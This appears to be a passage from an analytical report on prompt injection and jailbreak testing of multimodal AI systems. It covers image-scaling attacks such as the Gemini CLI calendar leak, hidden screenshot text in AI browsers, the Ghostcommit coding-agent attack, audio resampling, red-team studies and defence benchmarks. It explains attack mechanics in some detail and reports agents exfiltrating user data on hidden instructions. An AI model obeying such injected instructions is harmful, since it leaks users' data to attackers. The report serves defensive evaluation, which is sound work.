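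In one of their examples, a sign failed until the researchers changed its colours, with the wording unchanged. A tester therefore learns very little from a single sign that has no effect. The headline figures are maximums, so they can overstate how well the attacks usually work. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a maximum, 98%, for printed instructions across ten models.

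### Scoring perception, obedience and action

A harmful action requires the model to perceive the instruction, follow it and have the means to carry it out. The overall rate is

P(harm) = P(perceived) × P(followed, if perceived) × P(action, if followed).

Suppose these three rates are 90%, 80% and 75%, which multiply to an overall rate of 54%. Blurring every image might cut the first rate to 30%, and restricting the agent's tools might cut the last to 25%. Either change alone would lower the overall rate to 18%. But an attacker could counter the blurring with larger letters, and a model with restricted tools would still follow the attacker's instructions and might give the user a false answer.

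A tester can check whether the model perceived a hidden instruction by asking it, in a separate conversation, to transcribe all the text or speech in the file. As Chen and colleagues faded the text into the page, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to 0% on Claude but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini. A transcript would help show whether Claude was unable to read the faint text or read it and ignored it.

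*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to measure how often an agent obeys an injected instruction once it has been exposed to it. The tester finds the step at which the injected material first enters the agent's context, restores everything to that point and runs the rest many times. If the agent complies in 6 of 20 reruns, its obedience rate after exposure is 30%. For a video service, the equivalent is to confirm that the sampler kept the frame containing the instruction before counting a run as resistance.

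A changed answer doesn't prove that the model followed a hidden instruction either. In *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026), six video models became less accurate when a wrong answer appeared as text on the frames, even though the text contained no command. As in the chess-match example, testers need a control file without the command.

Testing the last stage requires evidence from outside the model. *Divide and Inject* (2026) instructs its judge not to count merely reading the malicious content as a success. Zhang and colleagues go further, using page addresses, the agent's recorded actions and server logs to score whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it and completed the harmful action. These are the results for the computer-use agent.

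| Defence | Reached the page | Interacted with it | Harmful action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 76.7% | 0.0% | 24.3% |
| DeAction | 64.7% | 64.7% | 60.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 52.8% | 52.8% | 36.9% |

SnapGuard, which looks for unusual screenshots and suspicious phrases, has the best overall score, with 24.3% of attacks succeeding. It let the agent reach the attacker's page more often than the other two defences did, and raised the alarm only there, because the page was nearly empty. This stopped every sign-in and permission attack. The direct downloads had no second page to trigger the alarm, and about 131 of those 180 runs (73%) succeeded. The overall figure combines these results, so it would badly mislead an operator who is mainly worried about malicious files.

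Blocking the attacker's output can also leave damage that a success rate doesn't record. Hong and colleagues compare the model's next-token probabilities with the injection present, Q, and with it blanked out, S:

dependence = ½[KL(Q‖S) + KL(S‖Q)],

where KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A value of zero means that the injection has no influence. For sound, the smaller model scored 6.26 without a defence, 5.15 with ARGUS and 0.0095 with ERASE. ARGUS had blocked nearly all the commands, but the model answered only 33.1% of users' questions correctly, compared with 60.6% for the undefended model on clean recordings. This measure requires access to the model's probabilities. An outside tester can get a rougher idea by comparing its accuracy with and without the injection.

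### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most defences look better when the attacker doesn't know about them. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a description of the defence and the defence's feedback, and let it revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds. Against SnapGuard, the share of runs in which the computer-use agent took harmful actions rose from 24.3% to 78.3%. SnapGuard had relied heavily on how plain a page looked, and the attacker could change the background. Against the defence that put examples in the prompt, the share rose from 36.9% to 69.8%.

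DeAction uses a second model to check whether each proposed action fits the user's task. With the computer-use agent, the rate of harmful actions rose from 60.9% to 88.3% after the attacker adapted. With the browser-use agent, the rate rose less, from 70.4% to 74.1%, but DeAction also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

Retraining a detector on the attack pages cut harmful actions on those pages to zero for both agents, but the attacker had no chance to adapt to the new detector. The retrained detector also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent, up from 1.1%, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general.

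Training the model itself gave the best results in the experiments by Hong and colleagues, but they didn't test an adaptive attacker either. In the method's favour, the test instructions differed from those used in training, but the format was the same, with the injection in a separate block or clip. ERASE may do less well when the instruction is mixed with material the user needs, such as a line within a genuine document, because blanking out the instruction for training could remove that material too.

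Chen and colleagues tested seven simple defences on attack images they had optimised without those defences in place. Shrinking and re-enlarging the image cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 4% on GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 57% on Gemini. The most consistent defence extracted the text separately and surrounded it with warnings not to obey it, leaving success rates of 5% to 21%. An attacker who optimised against these defences would probably do better.

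A prompt telling the model to use tools only at the user's request lowered the rate on Gemini from 85% to 18%, but on GPT-5.5 only from 47% to 46%. Chen and colleagues also simulated OpenClaw, an AI assistant, in a public chat channel, where a stranger used a message and an image to try to make it overwrite a settings file that it loads at startup. The attack succeeded in 90% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Gemini. Software that refused all changes to that file from the channel would have blocked the write however the attack was worded, because the model can't waive a limit that ordinary software enforces.

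None of these experiments measured how well such limits work, so the case for them is based on reasoning, not test results. A web agent's browser could allow downloads and password entry only on approved sites, checking the real address, which the screenshot doesn't show. The agent would then need the user's approval for any new site, and users may start approving everything by habit. Tool limits also don't protect someone wearing smart glasses who asks whether the stairs are safe, because the harm comes from the false answer itself.

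## Security researchers' tests of deployed products

Laboratory researchers usually send a prepared image straight to a model and record the reply. In a product, software that the vendor rarely describes resizes the image first. The model may also have permission to read a calendar or send email, and the user sees only what the screen shows. Testing the live product covers all of this, but the tester can't inspect the intermediate steps, and the vendor may change the product at any time.

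*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes images that look harmless to a person checking them at full size but show a written instruction once a product shrinks them.

### How a picture changes when it shrinks

The simplest way to shrink a picture is nearest-neighbour sampling. To reduce a picture fourfold in each direction, the software divides it into blocks of 4×4 pixels and keeps one pixel from each. For a 2048×2048 picture, it keeps 262,144 of 4,194,304 pixels, or one in 16. The small picture depends only on those pixels, so most of what a person sees in the large picture has no effect on the small one.

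Suppose 15 pixels in a block are white, with a brightness of 255, and the one that the software keeps is black, with a brightness of 0. The block's average brightness is

15 × 255 ÷ 16 ≈ 239,

so it looks nearly white from a normal distance. In the small picture, the whole block becomes one black pixel. Many such blocks can form letters that appear in the large picture only as faint speckles. If the software averaged all 16 pixels, the result would be 239 and the letters would almost disappear.

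Two other common methods, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, blend several pixels but give some far more weight than others. Bicubic interpolation uses 16 pixels around each sampling point. When OpenCV's version shrinks an image fourfold, it gives the four pixels in the middle of each block a combined weight of 1.41 and the outer twelve −0.41. A few bright pixels in the middle of a dark block can therefore brighten the small picture much more than the large one.

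Trail of Bits released an open-source tool, Anamorpher, that generates images for all three methods. For bicubic interpolation, it starts with a picture that has large dark areas and adjusts the most heavily weighted pixels. When the picture shrinks, the dark background turns red and black letters become visible. The company shows examples but doesn't report testing how many people notice something odd in the full-size images.

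Image-scaling attacks are older than today's language models. *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) describes a 2019 demonstration by Xiao and colleagues in which a picture of sheep became a picture of a wolf when it was scaled down. Such an image could make a classifier give the wrong label. If a model reads text and follows instructions, the hidden picture can contain a command.

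Whether an image-scaling attack works can depend on which image library a system uses and on the library's settings. In *Machine Learning Attack Series*, Johann tried the attack on an image classifier called Husky AI and found that it didn't work with PIL's default settings. An earlier version of Husky AI had used OpenCV's default settings, which were vulnerable, but Johann had switched libraries for another reason. When PIL shrinks a picture with bilinear or bicubic interpolation, it widens the area it blends so that no pixels are skipped, whereas OpenCV does not.

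### Identifying a product's resizing method

An attack image made for one resizing method may fail under another. Even methods with the same name differ between libraries in how they align pixels, treat edges and smooth fine detail. Trail of Bits therefore had to identify each product's resizing method before attacking it. To do so, the researchers made test images with checkerboards, concentric circles, bands, slanted edges and moiré patterns (the ripples that appear when fine patterns overlap).

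A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide can distinguish nearest-neighbour scaling from averaging. If a product halves the image's width and height by nearest neighbour, every pixel it keeps has the same colour, so the result is solid black or white, whereas averaging each 2×2 block gives solid grey. A sharp edge helps identify bicubic interpolation, whose negative weights can leave a thin bright or dark line beside the edge. According to Trail of Bits, the patterns were usually enough to identify both the scaling method and the library.

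Some products never display the shrunken image that the model receives, so an outside tester may have to ask the model what it sees. Because the model can misread a fine pattern, the tester should repeat the question with several patterns and sizes. The final size also matters because it determines which pixels remain. If the vendor updates its image library or changes the size, the tester has to start again.

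### From a shrunken image to a leaked calendar

Trail of Bits demonstrated image-scaling attacks on these products:

- Gemini CLI, a Google tool that people use by typing commands in a terminal
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's website for developers who want to try out models
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line program
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
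- Genspark, an AI agent service from another company

Trail of Bits says the problem extends far beyond this list, but doesn't name any other products. The first five all belong to Google and may share resizing software, so they could all have the same weakness.

The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that lets one program operate others, including Google Calendar and email. When a user uploaded an ordinary-looking image, Gemini CLI shrank it without showing a preview, and the model followed the instruction that appeared in the smaller version. It used Zapier to read the user's calendar and email the data to the attacker.

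The model could send the calendar data without the user's approval because the researchers had used the default configuration for the Zapier connector, which marks Zapier's tools as trusted. Gemini CLI doesn't require approval for trusted tools. With approval turned on, the image could still have misled the model, but the user would have seen a request to send calendar data after supplying only a picture. A laboratory test that recorded only whether the model repeated the hidden text would have missed the leak.

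Vertex AI Studio shows the user the original high-resolution image beside the model's answer, although the model received a smaller version. A developer trying to understand a strange answer would therefore not see the image the model received.

### Google's response and later changes

According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary for investors, Google acknowledged the findings but didn't consider them a security vulnerability in its default configuration, because the attack requires a user to override safety settings. Trail of Bits also describes its setup as a default. Both statements can be true because Trail of Bits meant the Zapier connector's default and Google meant its own. The distinction matters little to someone who accepts the connector's standard settings.

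Google's response also addresses only the leak. Requiring approval doesn't stop Vertex AI Studio from showing the user one image and the model another. Trail of Bits doesn't report a reply from Genspark or a date for any fix, and Google doesn't appear to have announced a release that changes the resizing.

Google dealt with another flaw in Gemini CLI much more openly. According to SC Media, the security company Tracebit reported on 27 June 2025 that the tool could run hidden commands and leak a user's data, and Google fixed this on 25 July in version 0.1.14, so users can check whether they have the fix. Google stressed sandboxing in its statement about the fix, but Tracebit noted that Gemini CLI runs without a sandbox by default. A sandbox probably wouldn't have stopped the calendar leak, because the data left through a connection that the user had set up.

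Without a version number, a later tester can't easily tell why an attack failed to reproduce. Google may have changed the resizing, the model or the rules for approving tools, or the model may not have followed the instruction that time. Even ten failures in a row don't rule out the last explanation, because an attack that works 25% of the time has about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of failing ten times running. A tester can narrow down the cause by first rerunning the test patterns. If the resizing is unchanged, the tester can ask the model to transcribe the image, then send the same instruction in plain view. If the model transcribes the hidden text but doesn't act on the instruction in either form, the protection comes from the model or the software around it, and the resizing is still open to attack.

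Announced fixes also need retesting. *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, that led its assistant to follow instructions on web pages it was summarising. Perplexity's fixes later proved incomplete.

### Faint text in screenshots

Comet also lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib tested this feature in October 2025 by hiding instructions in an image as light-blue text on a yellow background. A person could hardly see the words, but Comet extracted them and passed them to the model with the user's question. The model then used its browser tools to follow the hidden instructions.

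This attack works without resizing. The user and the model receive the same picture, but the model is better at reading it. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that a separate text recogniser extracts the words, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet's code isn't public. If they're right, a fix could label the extracted words as untrusted before the model sees them, but if the model reads the pixels directly, there may be no text to label.

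The damage can be severe because a browser assistant acts with the user's logins. A hidden instruction on one website could lead it to open the user's email or bank account on another.

Chaikin and Sahib got a different result with a second AI browser, Fellou. It showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones. The user didn't have to request a summary, only ask Fellou to visit the attacker's page, because the browser automatically sent the page's content to its model. A tester who tried only hidden text might have concluded that Fellou was fairly safe.

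The researchers reported the screenshot flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it 20 days later. They gave Fellou 62 days before publishing. Their timeline doesn't record a fix by either company. The researchers work for Brave, which had a commercial interest in the result because it makes a competing browser and was planning its own AI browsing features. The post describes the setup in enough detail for others to check, but doesn't include the number of failed attempts.

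In a test reported in June 2026, the security company LayerX used a fake game to get six AI browser tools to ignore their safety rules (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). All six leaked sensitive data, and most of the vendors hadn't fixed the problem when the article appeared. The attack used no hidden image, so fixing how a browser handles screenshots wouldn't stop it.

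### Instructions stored in a software project

Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City demonstrated an attack on AI coding agents. The attacker proposes a change to a software project. The change adds an image containing written instructions and edits AGENTS.md, a file of standing directions for coding agents, to point to the image. A human reviewer may read the changed text but never open the image.

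According to Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026), the image has no effect until a developer later asks an agent for help with an unrelated task. The agent then reads the image and follows its instructions, opening the file where the project keeps its passwords and access keys. It writes the file's contents into the new code as a list of whole numbers, disguised as a record of the code's origin, so a search for passwords in their usual form won't find them.

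### Can converting sound reveal a hidden command?

Trail of Bits' work also became a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025). The abstract adds two other kinds of conversion that might reveal an injected instruction: dithering, which imitates shades of colour with patterns of dots, and the transformation of sound.

Audio can have a problem similar to the missing-pixel problem. Many recordings have 48,000 samples per second, but speech models often take 16,000. If a program keeps only every third sample, tones above 8,000 hertz reappear at a lower pitch because the new sample rate can't represent them. A tone of 19,000 hertz, too high for most adults to hear, becomes one of 3,000 hertz, well within the range of speech. Good resampling software prevents this by removing the high tones first.

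A tester can check whether the filter is missing or too weak with a harmless recording of a 19,000-hertz tone and some silence. If the service lets the tester see the converted sound, a tone at 3,000 hertz reveals the fault. Without that access, the tester could ask the model whether it hears a tone, though a model trained mainly on speech may answer poorly.

The abstract names Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark as targets of the image attack, but doesn't name a product in which resampling revealed a spoken command. vLLM's channel-mixing flaw shows that converting audio can change the sound a model receives. The inaudible commands that worked on the Doubao phone relied on its microphone, not on file conversion, so they don't show whether resampling an uploaded file would have the same effect.

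### How often do scaling attacks work?

A successful demonstration shows that an attack worked at least once. Trail of Bits' article could look the same whether the attack on Genspark worked with the first image or took 50. The article also gives no count of products that the researchers tried without success. Laboratory studies report success rates, but their conditions differ from those of the product tests.

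In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash through its public interface, repeatedly altering each image based on the model's answers. They report success in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 of 100 with another. These figures deserve little weight because the study used only 20 images and counted changed classifications as successes, so the rates don't measure how often Gemini followed a hidden instruction. The abstract also gives a different success rate, 84.5%. The timings are inconsistent too, since 12 calls at the stated average of 26 seconds each would take over five minutes, but the average attack reportedly took about two.

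Zhao, Ji and colleagues ran a more careful experiment in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026). They used an image generator to hide text in busy scenes, such as foliage and woven cloth, and showed 300 of these images to four commercial models. A trial counted as a success if the model didn't report the text at 512×512 pixels but did after the image was shrunk. The table shows the average success rate for each final size.

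| Final size | Share of original pixels | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64×64 | 1.6% | 58.75% |
| 128×128 | 6.3% | 17.68% |
| 224×224 | 19.1% | 6.85% |
| 336×336 | 43.1% | 5.60% |

The attack therefore works mainly when an image shrinks drastically. The researchers chose 64×64 as a stress test and don't suggest that products normally use it.

Models rarely acted on the hidden text, even when they could read it. Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages and gave two agents tasks on those pages. The agent running Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 68% of runs but took a related harmful action in only 4.0%, compared with 2.3% of baseline runs. For GPT-4o, the rate of harmful actions rose from 1.7% to 3.7%. With 300 cases, these are increases of five and six harmful actions, which could be due to chance.

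These low rates don't measure how often Trail of Bits' attack works, because this experiment used a different kind of image. Trail of Bits' tool, Anamorpher, calculates exact pixel values for one resizing method. The images in this experiment use broad patterns of light and dark that form letters when the fine detail blurs. A product that averages every pixel may therefore be safe from Anamorpher's images but still reveal the letters in these. In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues, the success rate was 67% when images were shrunk by averaging and 68% with ordinary shrinking.

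### Limiting size, showing previews and requiring approval

Trail of Bits recommends that services limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. This removes the mismatch, because the model gets the picture the user chose, but it is inconvenient. A typical 12-megapixel phone photo is about 4,000 pixels wide, so a service with a 1,000-pixel limit would reject it and users would have to shrink it themselves, though they could check the result before uploading it. Full-size video frames use too many tokens, so the limit for video would have to be very strict, and most services will have to keep shrinking frames.

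A service that must shrink images could stop the simplest attacks, with few drawbacks, by choosing a method that uses every pixel. But Trail of Bits warns against relying on the least vulnerable method, and the results for averaging support that warning.

The company next recommends showing users the exact image that the model receives, including in command-line tools. The preview has to come from the same processed copy, because if the web page makes its own thumbnail from the original, the browser may use a different resizing method and the hidden words may not appear. For a single photo in a chat, a correct preview would expose the kind of text that Anamorpher produces.

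Previews are less useful in the other cases. Nobody will inspect the 600 frames that Gemini samples from a ten-minute video. In the coding attack, the agent opens the image during a later task, when the developer isn't expecting one. Comet's users had already missed the faint text in the screenshot, so seeing it again wouldn't help much. If the system used a separate text recogniser, a list of all the words it extracted would be more useful.

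Software can also make the comparison. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, ScaleGuard, that reads an image at full size and in nine smaller versions, and rejects it if text appears consistently only in the smaller ones. On a set of 70 attack images, ScaleGuard reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and it didn't reject any of 70 matching clean images. After the attacker had one round to adapt, ScaleGuard still reduced the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on a different set. The drawback is that ten readings per image would mean 6,000 for a video with 600 sampled frames. The researchers don't report how long the checks take.

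Trail of Bits considers secure system design the strongest defence, and says text in an image shouldn't be able to trigger a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. Unlike a check on resizing, requiring confirmation also covers faint text, spoken commands and attacks nobody has thought of yet. It would have given the user a chance to stop the calendar leak.

However, the confirmation has to show the whole action. In Tracebit's attack on Gemini CLI, the researchers put a harmless search command first, then a long run of spaces, then commands that sent the user's data to a remote server. ITPro's *A flaw in Google's new Gemini CLI tool could've allowed hackers to exfiltrate data* reports that version 0.1.14 shows every command the tool tries to run and asks for approval of anything suspicious. For the calendar leak, a useful confirmation would name the recipient and show the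 text of the email instead of displaying only "Allow Zapier?"

The Black Hat abstract suggests a stricter design called the action-selector pattern, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions written by the developer. If the list includes "show today's appointments" but has no way to email an address supplied by the model, a hidden instruction can't send the calendar to a stranger. It could still make the model choose the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe to run by mistake. The assistant also can't do anything its developer didn't plan for, which rules out much of what people connect to Zapier.

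## Red-team exercises and developers' release tests

In a red-team exercise, people or programs play the attacker, and the organisers count how many attempts succeed. These exercises can therefore provide the success rates that demonstrations like the calendar leak lack. Many test for jailbreaks, in which a user seeks help that the model is supposed to refuse. Testers of a multimodal system also need to know whether a model that refuses a typed request will still refuse it when part of it arrives as an image or a recording.

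### The same requests with and without an image

For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), Van Doren and Ford had 26 experienced red teamers write 363 pairs of prompts asking for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Each pair used the same strategy, such as role play, in a text-only prompt and in a prompt that combined text with an image. Four models answered all 726 prompts, and 17 other people rated the harmfulness of each of the 2,904 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote it or whether the prompt had included an image.

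About 62% of Pixtral 12B's answers were harmful, compared with 39% for Qwen VL Plus, 19% for GPT-4o and about 10% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Text-only attacks worked slightly better overall than attacks with images, although the researchers had expected images to help the attacker.

Newer models have replaced all four, and the team later sent the same prompts to a successor of each (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*). The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

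| Model | Text only | Text and image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | 63% | 61% |
| Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31% | 47% |
| Qwen Omni | 33% | 35% |

Text-only attacks were slightly more successful overall, but the results differed by model. On GPT-4o, they succeeded more than three times as often as attacks with an image, while Qwen VL Plus was more vulnerable to attacks with an image. In the newer models, the gap almost disappeared except in Pixtral. GPT-5 became equally vulnerable to both kinds of prompt mainly because the success rate of attacks with images tripled.

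The paper's text gives different rates for the older models, including 4% and 7% for GPT-4o. The table is more credible because it matches the overall rates in the original study.

The second round used 12 raters instead of 17, and a stricter panel could have made the newer models look worse. But a stricter panel would also have raised the rates for Pixtral and Qwen, whose overall rates fell. The rates for the newer GPT and Claude models may also have risen because these models refused outright much less often, which left more responses that could be harmful.

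### Lettering and altered speech

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, October 2025) found much larger weaknesses in how models handle images and sound. It used 1,900 prompts, consisting of 190 requests in ten versions each. One version was text, three put some or all of the words in an image, and six were synthetic speech. One of the speech versions was unaltered, and the other five had simple changes to properties such as speed, pitch or volume. Of the 190 requests, 100 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 60 other harmful subjects and 30 child sexual exploitation.

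For the weapons requests, the most effective image method succeeded up to 89% of the time against two Llama 4 models. Peak success rates against GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V were only 17% to 24%. Unaltered speech succeeded 25% of the time against GPT-4o Audio, and one simple alteration raised this to 74%. The same alteration succeeded 75% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the other harmful subjects, most speech versions succeeded less than 10% of the time.

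Some of the paper's broader claims go beyond its results. It reports success above 70% on weapons requests "across all models", which can't be true if two models peaked at 24% or less. It contrasts GPT-4o's 0% success rate for text with 74% for audio, but the text and audio went to different versions of the model. The two Gemini models apparently had no text-only test. The comparison between unaltered and altered speech is stronger evidence, because the same model received both.

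### Why the two studies disagree

The image prompts in the two studies differed in where they put the harmful words. Kumar and colleagues always moved at least the key words into the image. In Van Doren and Ford's study, only 89 of the 363 image prompts (25%) did that. Another 211 paired a harmless picture with a harmful typed request, which a text filter could still catch. If putting the words in the image raised the success rate by 20 percentage points and the other prompts made no difference, the average across all image prompts would rise by only 5 points.

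Kumar and colleagues also left out types of image prompt that had worked poorly on the models they were testing. Their results therefore suggest what an attacker can achieve after discarding weak methods, whereas Van Doren and Ford's results average everything the red teamers wrote. The 75% and 89% figures are also the best results from several methods, and choosing the best of several noisy results tends to overstate how well that method works.

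GPT-4o is the only model that both studies tested with images. Attacks with an image succeeded 9% of the time in one study and at most 24% in the other. The text results differ more: attacks succeeded 30% of the time when people wrote the prompts and 0% when a program generated them. Much of the disagreement about GPT-4o may therefore come from the text prompts, since adding an image can raise the success rate further when the attack never works as text.

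The two studies also covered different subjects. Van Doren and Ford had no separate category for weapons, the category in which Kumar and colleagues found the highest rates. A panel of people did the scoring in one study, and a single language model did it in the other.

A fairer comparison would give one model the same words as typed text, lettering in an image and speech, with the same number of attempts and the same grader. The tester would also ask the model to transcribe each image and recording, as in tests of hidden instructions.

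### What people can add

People can write prompts in which the picture and the text are harmful only in combination. For example, a photo may identify a product that a filter would block by name, while the typed question refers only to "this product". The program that Kumar and colleagues used converts an existing request to another form, so it wouldn't invent that kind of attack. Van Doren and Ford's red teamers had to use the same strategy for both prompts in a pair, which makes the comparison fairer but may have kept them from finding the best attacks that need an image.

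Neither study gave people and programs the same time or budget, so the studies don't show which finds more problems. A program can easily test thousands of variations on an idea, while a person may be more likely to notice an unusual connection between a picture and a sentence.

Public competitions draw on many more people. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large one, run by the security company Gray Swan, on prompt injection against AI agents. The paper's co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes. From its competitions, Gray Swan built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and computer use. Computer use is the multimodal part, in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface.

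Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models, so these attacks are stronger than a typical competition entry, but they may be weaker than attacks written for the model under test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, models that took part in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because many of the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that did not take part.

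Against Fable 5.1, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time overall. The rate was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tools. Computer use seems to have been the weakest area, but the tasks differed too, so the results don't show that an instruction works better on a screen than in text. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested those models through their public services, which may include additional safeguards.

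Changes to a benchmark can considerably alter a model's score. In July 2026, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. In the September card, the same two models scored 4.8% and 6.5%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and changed how it ran the tests. Comparing Opus 5's July score with a newer model's September score could therefore make the newer model look less secure only because the test was harder.

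### Anthropic's tests of coding, computer and browser use

Anthropic's card also gives results for attackers with many more attempts. Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, searches for injections that work and learns from the results. For the browser test, professional red teamers developed attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on newer ones. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1. The safeguards in the last column include probes that check material for injected instructions before the model acts on it and, in the browser test, a filter that can block dangerous actions.

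| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser, human-written attacks | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |

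In the first coding test of Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave 95% of the valid responses. Anthropic runs filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests, and when one blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model may answer instead. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests and again followed no injected instructions.

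That doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that went to Opus 4.8. The filter didn't divide the requests at random, and the ones it blocked may have included the most effective attacks. The combined rate is still useful to customers, because they get the same mixture of models. But the rate could change if Anthropic adjusted the filter, even if both models stayed the same.

The browser test with safeguards used attacks that red teamers had written for an older model and couldn't revise after seeing how the new safeguards performed. In the laboratory experiments with pop-ups, defences that stopped most fixed attacks did much worse once the attacker could adapt. The score of 0 out of 110 therefore shows that the safeguards stop these attacks, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop new ones.

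Anthropic also tested whether the model would refuse harmful requests from its own user. Without additional safeguards, Mythos 5.1, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, refused 85.7% of 112 harmful computer-use tasks. The older Claude Opus 5 refused 93.8%.

The card gives no separate injection rates for uploaded images, sound or video. In the browser test, attacks reached the model through screenshots or the page's text, and Anthropic reports one rate for both, so a customer can't tell whether an instruction works better in a picture than in the page's text. The card's multimodal section covers capabilities, such as reading charts and using a computer. These results are also one release old, since Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

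### How repeated attempts change the result

In the first coding test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of 40 scenarios (78%). The per-attempt rate is more useful for estimating how often a single malicious file would succeed, while the per-scenario rate matters more if an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

The choice of measure can also change how good a defence looks. Anthropic's probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, so they would help a lot against an attacker who gets only one attempt. They would help very little over 200 attempts, where the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, down from 38.

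Anthropic describes the test as deliberately permissive. Shade trained on the same scenarios that Anthropic used to measure its success, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target system works, and each failed attempt increases the chance of detection. The point about detection applies only if the service looks for repeated attacks. If the operator doesn't log suspicious inputs, an attacker may not have to stop early.

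According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, because if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed in every scenario.

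Successful attacks can also cluster in one scenario. In the September computer-use test, two attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario, and one worked only after the request had passed to Opus 4.8. Five succeeded against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, all in the same scenario. Opus 5 did worse if attempts are counted, even though fewer scenarios were affected, and Anthropic considers the difference in attempts too small to distinguish from chance.

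Van Doren and Ford sent each prompt to each model once, so their rates of 10% to 62% are for single attempts. An attacker who could reword a refused request would presumably do better. Kumar and colleagues made six speech versions of each request but report each version's success rate separately, so the share of requests for which at least one version worked could be higher than the best version's rate.

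### How reliable are the graders?

Human raters can disagree about what counts as harmful. Van Doren and Ford measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Their overall value was about 0.80, which is high, but agreement was notably lower for Claude's answers. The researchers attribute this to Claude's many refusals rather than to real disagreement about harm.

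The formula shows how that could happen. Suppose two people rate answers as harmful or harmless and disagree about 5% of them. If half of their ratings are "harmful", chance would produce 50% disagreement, so alpha is 0.90. If only 5% of their ratings are "harmful", chance would produce 9.5% disagreement, and alpha falls to 0.47. A low alpha for a model that nearly always refuses may therefore be a poor measure of the raters' quality.

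The raters were native speakers of US English, and people elsewhere might judge some answers differently. The success rate also appears to count any harmful content, so an answer with only minor consequences counts as much as an extremely harmful one. Publishing the full distribution of ratings avoids this problem.

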